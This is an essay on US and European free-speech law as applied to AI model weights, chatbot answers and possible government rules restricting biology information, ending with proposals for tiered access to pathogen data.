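The argument that model weights are protected speech starts with the encryption rulings. In 2024, when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on AI, civil-society groups and academics warned it that courts might apply the First Amendment to controls on publishing weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) also advised the government that it might have to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

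Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that programmers can use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a computer uses to process an input. Even a skilled engineer can't learn much from them without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concedes that weights, like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, might count as scientific data, but says people mainly use them to make a computer do something.

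He also borrows an argument from Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who criticised the Junger decision. Kerr argued that if an object became speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything. Handing someone a new padlock would count as speech because it is the best way to show how the padlock works, and so would robbing a bank, because it is the best way to teach bank robbery.

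*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which Alex Mark wrote under Aaron Scher's supervision, reaches a similar conclusion. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages and discuss them, but not weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They think it likely also protects text that a person produces with a model. In the abstract, Mark writes more cautiously that the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the paper, presents it as a starting point.

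They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein. This supporting argument is weaker than it looks because, as Rozenshtein more precisely describes the ruling, the panel didn't decide the question. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes weights as the data on which an AI system's algorithms work, which would make Sorrell a more relevant precedent than Bernstein.

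Rozenshtein and Mark and Scher are probably right that model weights are not themselves speech, but this may not settle the matter for biology. Ink is not speech either, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. If the government banned a set of weights because the model explains virology too well, a court could see the ban as a way to suppress the explanations. Rozenshtein agrees that limits on weights might violate users' rights if they stopped people from using the model. He compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban even though its object code is not itself protected. But he adds that most people use models that run on a company's servers, so they never need the weights.

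A requirement to guard a model's weights against theft would raise few of these problems, because customers could still ask the model anything. A ban on publishing the weights of a biology model would raise more, especially if no company offered the same model online.

### Whose speech an answer would be

A chatbot's answer looks more like ordinary speech than weights do, but its speaker is harder to identify. In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib reaches the conclusion stated in the title and also sets out the competing views. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that existing law does not rule out speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat the output as the speech of the system's programmers.

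Mark and Scher prefer to see the model as a tool and its output as an amplified form of the user's speech. They do not think the tool's unpredictability removes the user's protection. This view fits someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper, but it fits a biology question badly, because a student who asks how a virus enters a cell doesn't yet know the answer and can hardly be expressing it.

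The main argument against protection is that nobody intends to say what a chatbot writes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* explains this through a 2021 paper in which the AI researcher Emily Bender and three colleagues described language models as stitching together word sequences without any intent to communicate. A developer does not know what a model will write about a virus before it answers, and often does not learn of the answer afterward.

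Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide what answers an AI may give. This is mostly an argument about consequences, but the consequences are serious. If chatbot answers had no protection at all, officials could order companies to remove criticism of the president as easily as advice on viruses.

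### Editorial choice

A developer could avoid the problem of intent by claiming that its speech lies in the rules it sets for the model. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision on the laws, but a majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, even if algorithms apply those standards.

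AI companies have standards too. Anthropic trains its models with a document it calls a constitution. An article in Lawfare describes the document as both a public statement of the company's values and a practical means of controlling the model. If the government rewrote it, the company would have a strong free-speech complaint.

A developer's claim that each of its model's answers is protected speech is weaker. The majority in Moody did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. A developer that tells its model to be accurate and helpful has chosen a general policy, but it has not obviously chosen to explain a particular experiment.

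A trial judge in California relied on a similar distinction in August 2026, when he refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), he held that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests rather than the platform's speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend speech.

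This distinction would help the government if applied to chatbots. It would protect a developer whose chatbot refuses to discuss virology, but officials worried about biology have no reason to stop refusals. A developer whose chatbot answers would have a weaker claim. However, the comparison with a mirror is incomplete, because a chatbot does more than rank other people's posts by what a user has clicked on. It writes new text, and its developer has trained it to prefer some kinds of answer to others.

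### The rulings on chatbots

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's account of the facts was true.

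Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to video games and other media that courts protect, but in her view it had not explained how they were similar. She also cited Barrett's opinion in Moody. She left the question open for later in the case, so Courthouse News overstated her decision when it reported that she had ruled language models are not speech.

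Several free-speech advocates criticised the order. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says in its full title that the order "misses the mark". Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only question a judge could reasonably ask is who the speaker was.

Goldman also noticed that the defendants had relied on their users' right to receive the output instead of a right of their own to publish it. He thinks this let them avoid calling themselves publishers, which could hurt them in other lawsuits, such as defamation suits. A developer defending biology answers would face the same choice, because claiming the answers as its own speech would make it harder to disclaim responsibility when someone misuses one.

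Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request in a brief arguing that the First Amendment must protect AI output like expression made with any other tool (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The parties later settled, so no higher court will rule on the case.

Other cases have not progressed much further. Litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the biology problem because it concerns information that allegedly helped someone plan an attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting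 Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the OpenAI case was still in its early stages and that courts had given no definitive guidance on chatbot speech.

xAI is also challenging a Minnesota law against "nudify" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. This case could matter more for a ban on biology answers than a suit for damages, because the law restricts in advance what an AI system may produce. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that Minnesota drafted the law too broadly, but also reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

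### The user's right to receive information

A court can consider the user's claim without deciding who is speaking. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted the mail, not on any rights of the foreign sender. In 1976 it let consumers challenge a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who observes that the law also protects the words of dead people because living readers benefit from them.

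Even Conway accepted in Garcia that users have a right to receive AI output, and she let the company assert that right on their behalf, although she was not yet willing to call the output speech. This is odd but not necessarily contradictory, since she was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue.

The main objection, from Mark and Scher, is that a reader's interest cannot by itself turn a machine's output into speech, just as the sound of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it. But a chatbot's answer, unlike that sound, can explain something. Its account of how flu spreads may contain the same sentences as a textbook, and the reader can learn from them, argue with them or repeat them to others.

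The right has limits. In 1972 the Court acknowledged that American professors had an interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, but still let the government refuse him a visa because it had given a legitimate reason. In 2024 the Court held that listeners need a specific connection to the speaker to sue over censorship. A subscriber who lost access to a chatbot's answers would probably have one, but someone who had never used the service probably would not.

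The right also assumes a willing speaker, so it gives users no claim against a developer that blocks virology by its own choice.

### A biology answer for an American adult

Suppose an adult citizen in Ohio asks a chatbot how a published experiment made a virus spread more easily, and the chatbot explains it correctly in English. The developer is willing to provide the answer and has no reason to suspect the user. Export licensing does not apply because no information goes to a foreigner. Congress then passes a law that forbids such answers.

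The First Amendment protects the journal article and the user's right to read it. The user therefore has a strong claim to receive the chatbot's explanation too, and a court would very probably require the government to justify the law. The developer could raise that claim for its users, as Character Technologies did, and would not have to prove that weights or code are speech. The developer's own claim as a speaker or editor is plausible but much less certain.

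None of this gives every biology answer absolute protection. The criminal ban on teaching people to make weapons would still apply. The government would also have more room to regulate an answer that consists of machine commands, or to require the developer to secure the model's weights.

The outcome is less clear if the model works out a new method, because the user could not point to a published article with the same content and perhaps nobody had known of the method before. However, the Supreme Court has never limited the right to receive information to what has already been published. An answer's novelty is therefore a better reason to think it dangerous than to decide that it isn't speech.

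## What courts would ask of a rule to withhold biological knowledge

Suppose Congress forbids chatbots to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, and a court finds that the law restricts speech. The law can still stand if the government justifies it. What the government must prove depends mainly on whether the law stops answers in advance and whether it affects honest users as well as criminals.

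### Licences and the Freedman safeguards

The government has the heaviest burden when it seeks a prior restraint, which judges presume to be invalid. To get a court order blocking a particular answer or paper, it would have to meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case by showing that disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licensing system would also have to follow procedural rules that come from a dispute over a film.

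A Baltimore cinema operator named Freedman showed a film called Revenge at Daybreak without submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted him anyway. He won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Justice William Brennan wrote that a state may require advance submission of films only with these safeguards:

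1. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or ask a court to stop the film.
3. Until the court rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
4. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system failed because it put the burden of going to court on the exhibitor and set no deadlines. In the only reported case that shows how long an appeal took, the film's distributor needed six months to win. Justice Brennan also doubted that a censor would be as sensitive to free speech as a judge, and noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

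A licence for AI models would need to work faster than that. The voluntary system in the June 2026 executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a model. A court might accept 30 days as a mandatory limit, especially since Brennan said deadlines could vary with an industry's practices. A court would probably reject a system that held back biology papers for much longer. *Dangerous Minds* (Vanzant, 2010) suggests secrecy orders of up to a year, modelled on those for patents, and warns that indefinite orders would probably conflict with the First Amendment. Even a year is many times longer than the delay the Court rejected in Chicago.

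A licensing agency would find the requirement to prove that speech is unprotected harder to meet than any deadline. Film boards looked for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. There is no similar exception for dangerous biological information, so the agency would have to show that a model's answers amounted to helping with a crime, or persuade the courts to recognise a new exception.

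### Classic and administrative prior restraints

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, which prohibits publication, from an administrative one, which lets people publish once they have official approval. They think a law classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable danger to justify it. They consider a licence for releasing AI models administrative, and expect courts to accept it if it has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify any refusal.

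A licence differs from a ban because a developer can meet the licence's conditions and then release its model. But Freedman's case concerned a licence from an administrative board, and Brennan still applied the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. His procedural safeguards were meant to help officials separate unprotected speech from protected speech, and an agency that follows them still may not suppress protected speech.

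Mark and Scher also define a classic prior restraint too broadly by including prohibitions by statute. Alexander v. United States, the 1993 Supreme Court case they cite, describes prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders issued before the speech occurs. An ordinary statute that penalises a company after its chatbot gives a forbidden answer would not fit that description. The difference may matter less for chatbots than for newspapers, because a company can obey such a statute only by using a filter to block forbidden answers before anyone reads them. A judge could be more suspicious of the statute for that reason.

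Distinguishing licences by what the official examines would be more useful. An agency that checks whether a developer has protected its weights and completed certain tests does not have to judge what the model says. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without the Freedman safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. An agency that reads a model's virology answers and refuses a licence because the answers are too helpful is much more like Maryland's film board.

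Mark and Scher expect licensing rules to include both content-based and content-neutral requirements, and they accept that a filter for biological weapons instructions would face strict scrutiny. But they also call blocking those instructions "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech", and contrast it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The two aims are very different, but Mark and Scher conclude that weapons instructions would still be speech.

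### Strict scrutiny and honest users

A ban on answering certain biology questions is content-based, so it must usually pass strict scrutiny. Preventing a deadly epidemic is clearly a compelling aim. Tailoring the rule closely enough to that aim is the difficult part. Volokh explains in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that the Supreme Court has used two different standards for tailoring.

Under the stricter standard, the government may not prevent a harmful use of speech by blocking its lawful uses. In 1957 the Court struck down a Michigan law that kept adults from buying books unsuitable for children. It had earlier told cities to punish people who litter instead of banning leaflets. A ban on explaining how viruses spread would almost certainly fail this standard, since most people who ask about it are probably students, doctors, scientists or curious members of the public.

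Under the more lenient standard, the government may block lawful speech if nothing less will prevent the harm. In 1992 the Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, although most campaigners intimidate nobody. Four justices reasoned that a narrower law would not work, partly because police generally had to stay away from the polls and so could not identify offenders. The government could similarly argue that a narrower rule would not work for chatbots because a chatbot cannot tell a student from a terrorist.

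AI companies' practices weaken that argument. Anthropic and OpenAI already give approved users fuller answers about biology, so a rule with an exception for verified researchers would be less restrictive than a complete ban. The exception would not help amateurs who have no institution, and a court might object to making people identify themselves before they can read about a subject. The Lamont ruling on communist propaganda sent by mail supports that objection, although the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding age checks for sexual websites weakens it.

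Mark and Scher point out that a rule does not have to be perfect to be constitutional. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, even though it allowed other kinds of fundraising. Mark and Scher suggest basing regulations on the safety frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI have already written. This would help officials define the forbidden subjects, but companies can be much more cautious than the Constitution allows the government to be. For example, a law copied from Anthropic's biology filter as it stood before the company loosened it in August 2026 would probably have restricted too much harmless speech.

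### Incitement and help with crime

Strict scrutiny would not apply if a biology answer belonged to a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as incitement. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

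A chatbot that explains a virology experiment is not urging anyone to break the law, so the government could not call the explanation incitement. But a developer could not rely on Brandenburg either if the government accused it of giving practical help to a criminal. The Department of Justice (1997) addressed this problem when Congress asked about instructions for making bombs and other weapons. In its *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) reprint in shortened form, the department argued that the harm does not have to be imminent when someone helps with a crime. Otherwise, a person who taught someone in October how to cheat on tax forms due in April could escape punishment.

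The department still thought that the First Amendment generally protects people who publish lawfully obtained facts, even if they can foresee that a reader may misuse them. It believed the government could punish publication if the publisher's purpose was to help criminals, but expected that purpose to be hard to prove when the publisher had no particular reader in mind.

Later that year, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a publisher that had admitted such a purpose. Paladin had sold a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man*. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse for money, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin. For the purposes of its defence, Paladin accepted that it had intended to help criminals and had known they would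 use the book to plan murders, but it argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The court disagreed and sent the case back for trial.

An AI developer is in a very different position, because it does not sell a general chatbot to help murderers and usually tries to block such uses. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the Fourth Circuit said that the First Amendment might prevent liability when a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information. Media companies had warned that they could be sued whenever someone copied a crime from a film or news report. The court replied that publishers in those cases almost never intend to help anyone commit the crime (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). The same reasoning would protect most AI companies, although it might not protect one that advertised a model to people who wanted biological weapons.

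However, the law is not settled. Volokh found appeals courts that had allowed people to be punished for speech they knew would help criminals, and two others that had applied Brandenburg even to speech intended to help them. The Supreme Court had not chosen between these approaches when he wrote. A prosecutor could therefore find some support, though little in Rice itself, for charging a developer that knew about a dangerous answer and did nothing.

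### Deference on national security

The government's most helpful precedent may be Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute prohibits giving such organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The human rights group asked the courts to rule that the statute could not apply to its plans, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three.

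The Court accepted that the statute restricted speech because of its content and applied a demanding test, but it deferred to Congress and the executive on whether the training would be dangerous. The majority reasoned that peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or make the group look more legitimate, and it did not require proof that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher conclude that courts could also accept evidence of future harm from AI, and they think help with biological weapons fits this precedent better than more abstract fears of losing control of AI.

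Judges would probably give weight to an official assessment of a pathogen's danger, as the Supreme Court did with the government's assessment of terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. But the Court stressed that the material-support statute covered only support given to or coordinated with listed foreign groups, and left people free to speak independently about those groups. A ban on answering virology questions would affect millions of people with no connection to terrorism. Deference would help the government prove that a subject is dangerous, but would do much less to justify keeping it from a medical student.

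Volokh would go further than the Court has. He tentatively supports an exception for information that helps people build nuclear or biological weapons, even when private scientists produced it and never agreed to secrecy. He would limit it to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident, to keep it from gradually spreading to ordinary crime. He acknowledges that such secrecy could hinder defensive research and public debate more than it hinders attackers.

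Volokh would not make courts estimate how likely the disaster is, because he thinks nobody can do this reliably. His threshold for the size of the harm is useful, but without some estimate of probability, the exception has the same weakness as Judge Warren's reasoning in the Progressive case, because officials can imagine ways that much of ordinary microbiology could lead to tens of thousands of deaths. A court should at least require evidence that the information would materially help someone who could not otherwise succeed.

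### Four possible rules

Congress could try at least four ways to keep chatbots from explaining how to make listed viruses spread more easily. It could ban answers to a defined class of questions, or require an agency to approve each model's answers on the subject before release. It could make developers leave papers with such methods out of their training data, or let victims of an attack sue a developer whose model had helped the attacker. No court has ruled on a measure like these, so the table is an analysis of how the tests would probably apply.

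| | Ban on answers | Licence before release | Duty to leave data out of training | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Not by itself, but an injunction to enforce it would be | Yes | Probably not, although it prevents answers in advance | No |
| Freedman safeguards | No | Yes, if officials judge the answers | No | No |
| Strict scrutiny | Yes | Yes, if approval depends on the answers | Probably, because the rule selects papers by subject | Probably, unless the developer deliberately helped with a crime |
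| Incitement | Does not justify the ban, because explaining is not urging | Does not justify the licence | Does not justify the duty | Applies only if the model urged an imminent attack |
| Help with crime | Covers only a small share of the answers | Hard to show before anyone has used the model | Hard to show before the model exists | The best basis for a claim |
| Deference on national security | Likely on the danger, less likely on the effect on honest users | The same, but it does not replace the safeguards | Likely on the danger, less likely on the need to exclude whole papers | Little, in a private lawsuit |
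| What the government must prove | These answers materially increase the risk, and no narrower rule would work | The answers are unprotected, and it can prove this to a judge quickly | Leaving out the papers reduces the risk, and filters or access checks would not be enough | In a private suit, the victims must prove that the answer contributed to the attack and that the developer meant to help or knew of the plan |
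| Where it is weakest | The ban also stops students and vaccine researchers | No established category of unprotected speech covers dangerous biology | The model loses useful knowledge for every user and may be able to look up the papers anyway | Developers rarely know or intend that a user will commit a crime |

The case for the training rule depends on how the developer distributes its model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check who its users are, so a judge would ask why every user must have a model trained without the biological data. Once a company publishes the weights, nobody can check who uses the copies. Leaving out the data may then be one of the few measures that still have some effect, which would help the government argue that it had chosen the least restrictive means that works.

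A licence would be easier to defend if the agency examined only the developer's security and testing procedures, but then the agency could not refuse a model because of a particular answer the model gave. The ban would also be easier to defend with an exception for verified researchers and a precise list of laboratory methods. But a narrower list would leave more gaps, and officials would have to publish enough detail for companies to know what to block.

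Liability best fits the tradition of punishing speech after it is published, but it might do little to prevent an attack, and no court award could compensate everyone affected by a pandemic. Volokh argues that damages can discourage too much speech, because publishers pay for the harm but do not receive most of the benefits their information brings to others. Damages can also discourage too little, because some people have no money to lose. After the Hit Man case cost Paladin money, several people posted the book online for free. A large AI company could pay damages and would probably become more cautious, but a small group that publishes modified weights might not.

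### Whether the harm is direct and immediate

The timing and directness of the harm matter most when the government wants to stop speech in advance. Its lawyers would argue that nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public, and that even a small laboratory could use it. Volokh observes that criminals who need technical information usually plan ahead, so instructions can be just as dangerous months before an attack as the day before.

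A developer would reply that an answer can lead to an epidemic only if a user wants to cause harm, obtains materials, carries out difficult laboratory work, and releases something that spreads as predicted. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography and emphasised that the feared harm depended on someone else's later crime. Even experts who have read the details can disagree about the danger, as the US advisers did over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper.

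The developer has the better argument under Stewart's test in most cases. Volokh's point about planning is persuasive, but it supports using a different test for technical help and doesn't show that the harm is immediate. The mistakes biologists found when they tested Anthropic's September 2026 model also show how uncertain the steps can be. The government could have a stronger case if someone were about to publish a complete, tested method for making a highly dangerous virus and only a few people knew it.

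A statute that passes strict scrutiny does not need to meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher note that the government in the Humanitarian Law Project case did not have to show that an attack was imminent. Officials who fear a gradual increase in risk would therefore do better with a narrow statute than with an injunction.

### Whether a model must withhold what a library offers

Much information about making weapons was already public when the Justice Department investigated in 1997. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications devoted largely to making bombs and similar weapons, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Volokh argues that when information is this easy to find, removing one copy does little to prevent crime, so the restriction harms free speech without a matching benefit.

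The Supreme Court's decision in Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989) also supports a developer challenging such a rule. Florida barred the mass media from naming victims of sexual offences, and a newspaper printed a name that the police had released by mistake. The Court ruled for the newspaper, partly because the law did not stop a private person from spreading the name maliciously. A developer could ask why its chatbot must withhold a published method when libraries, journals and search engines can provide it.

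The government would answer that a chatbot does more than supply documents, because it can choose the relevant papers, explain them to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong. Public information has also helped would-be attackers. According to the department, members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make the poison ricin, and were considering whom to attack when the FBI arrested them. The Court does not require a government to solve every part of a problem at once, so Congress could begin with chatbots if it showed that they add a distinct risk.

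Courts would probably strike down a rule that stopped a model from quoting or summarising an ordinary journal article. The government would have a better chance with a rule against detailed, personalised help in carrying out a dangerous experiment, because a library does not provide this. It would need evidence that the model helps people more than books and the internet do, ideally from trials that compare people using the model with similar people using only those sources. If both groups did equally well, the government would lose its main reason for treating the model differently.

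### When a request becomes coercion

The government could avoid many of these tests if companies withheld information voluntarily. Vanzant considers a voluntary system for reviewing biology papers "certainly" constitutional because the government would have no power to stop publication. That is correct only if researchers and publishers are free to refuse.

NRA v. Vullo (2024) sets out how courts distinguish persuasion from coercion. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The group alleged that she had also offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it helped to weaken gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would violate the First Amendment. Officials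 may criticise speech and try to persuade people to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress it.

Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences for refusing. By this standard, government requests to scientific journals have usually been lawful. The Congressional Research Service reports that when a journal published a paper on weaknesses in the milk supply, a US health official said through a spokesman that he regretted the decision and that the consequences "could be dire". He was criticising the journal rather than threatening it, and the bird flu request was not a threat either.

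A request from the Commerce Department to an AI company would raise more suspicion. After the department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, a developer privately asked to block a virology topic could reasonably see a threat even if the request did not mention exports. Government lawyers would reply that an agency must be able to discuss serious risks with the companies it regulates, and that a company may agree because it shares the concern. Both can be true, so the outcome would depend on the messages and on what happened to companies that refused.

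Courts may never see those messages, because a company that wants good relations with the government has little reason to sue. Other people affected by the pressure can sometimes sue instead. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for book publishers after a Rhode Island commission had pressured a distributor into dropping their books. A chatbot's users could try the same approach, but they would have to show that the government, not the company's own safety policy, had caused the chatbot to withhold answers.

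### Proportionality under the European Convention

Courts in European countries outside Russia and Belarus would start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to give and receive information. The article lets governments restrict that freedom for listed reasons, including national security, public safety, health and the prevention of crime. Any restriction must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". Judges take "necessary" to mean that the restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and they allow national authorities some discretion in deciding what is necessary.

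This test does not include the strong American presumption against prior restraint, but the European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints especially carefully. In 1991 it ruled on British orders that had stopped newspapers from printing material from Spycatcher, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The court accepted the orders for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret.

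A European government could therefore defend a brief licence requirement for an unpublished method more easily than the US government could. The Dutch licence requirement for Fouchier's paper would probably pass, because it caused little delay. An order to remove a published method from every chatbot would be harder to justify, for much the same reason that Britain lost on the later Spycatcher orders. The European Union is not a party to the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the corresponding right at least the same protection. The European Commission would therefore face a similar test if it required a developer to block biology answers.

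## Proposals for a restricted category of biological data

A government could also restrict biological information when scientists produce it, before any AI developer is involved. Two early designs, from 2006 and 2010, would have required scientists to get clearance before publishing. The main current proposal, a set of Biosecurity Data Levels, would limit who can use certain new datasets. None of these designs has become law.

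### Clearance before publication

In October 2005 the journal Science published a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. A senior health official learned of the paper so late that, according to the editor, the journal could not have stopped publication even if the government's advisory board had voted against it. In *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*, Gorman argued that the government needed earlier notice of such papers.

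Gorman also worried about what he called the "publisher's veto". If a journal publishes a paper before officials finish reviewing it, the dispute is over, because nobody can take the paper back. Publication also exempts the information from export controls, which exclude published material.

Gorman proposed that the president use emergency economic powers to remove the research exemption from the export rules for select agents, toxins and microbes associated with pandemics. Scientists would then need a licence to publish research on them. He meant this as a stopgap until the government wrote a permanent law.

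He expected officials to use the power sparingly, as they had with patents. At the end of the 2004 fiscal year, 4,885 patent secrecy orders were in effect, but only 61 applied to private parties in that period. The patent figures are weak evidence for his view, because an inventor can avoid a secrecy order by not seeking a patent, whereas publishing is a normal part of a scientist's job. Requiring a licence for every paper on a listed pathogen would resemble Maryland's film censorship, so it would need the same deadlines and court review.

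Gorman argued more persuasively that even if a finding could help vaccine developers, they could receive the methods privately without a journal publishing them. But the bird flu dispute later showed how hard private sharing is to arrange.

Vanzant examined a system modelled on the Invention Secrecy Act, the law on secret patents. Biologists would submit papers to a board, which could issue secrecy orders of varying strictness. Each order would last at most a year, giving the government time to prepare countermeasures. The system would favour publication and include a review process. Scientists who disobeyed an order could face criminal penalties.

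Vanzant nevertheless rejected the idea as "too heavy handed". A small agency would have to either read the papers carelessly or delay them for a long time. A narrow list of subjects would miss new dangers, while a broad one would restrict harmless work. A scientist who disagreed with an order could still publish anonymously online, and the threat of prosecution might drive young researchers out of the field.

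He also doubted that Congress had the power to pass such a law, because patent secrecy rests on its authority to grant patents, and a biologist who publishes a paper receives no similar benefit. This doubt is probably overstated, and free speech is a more serious obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act covers information that nobody has tried to patent, and Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes much commercial research.

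### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose restricting datasets instead of reviewing papers. Their main concern is biological AI models, which are trained on genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends more on outside controls.

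The proposal sorts data by what a model could learn from them:

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity and measures to trace leaks |
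| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with the strictest checks |

The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which link a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these data matter most because living cells are too complex for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour reliably from its sequence alone.

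In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and never receive a copy of it. Someone checks the results before they are released. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. Jassi Pannu, a physician and co-author of the proposal, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that Britain's OpenSAFELY platform already handles medical records in a similar way and covers 95 percent of the population. However, medical researchers don't usually train large AI models on such platforms, and doing so would require much more computing power. Some of the proposed security tools are also immature. For example, a watermark hidden in a dataset may not survive editing or laboratory work.

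The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who supports tiered access, argues that removing data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health. Most of the data needed for future biological models do not exist yet, so a rule limited to new data could still matter. But data that are already public would remain available to anyone training a model.

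The proposal would also do little about chatbots that explain published virology. *BioTIER* (2026) suggests sorting information in a similar way for language models. Developers would remove the most dangerous material from training data and make models refuse questions about it. Verified scientists could get answers on a second group of subjects, and everything else would stay open to all users.

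### The Pathogen Data Board

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would turn the five levels into precise rules based on virus family, the traits under study and the amount of data, and would update them regularly.

The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting them. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision within a guaranteed time, and the Board would review the most concerning kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

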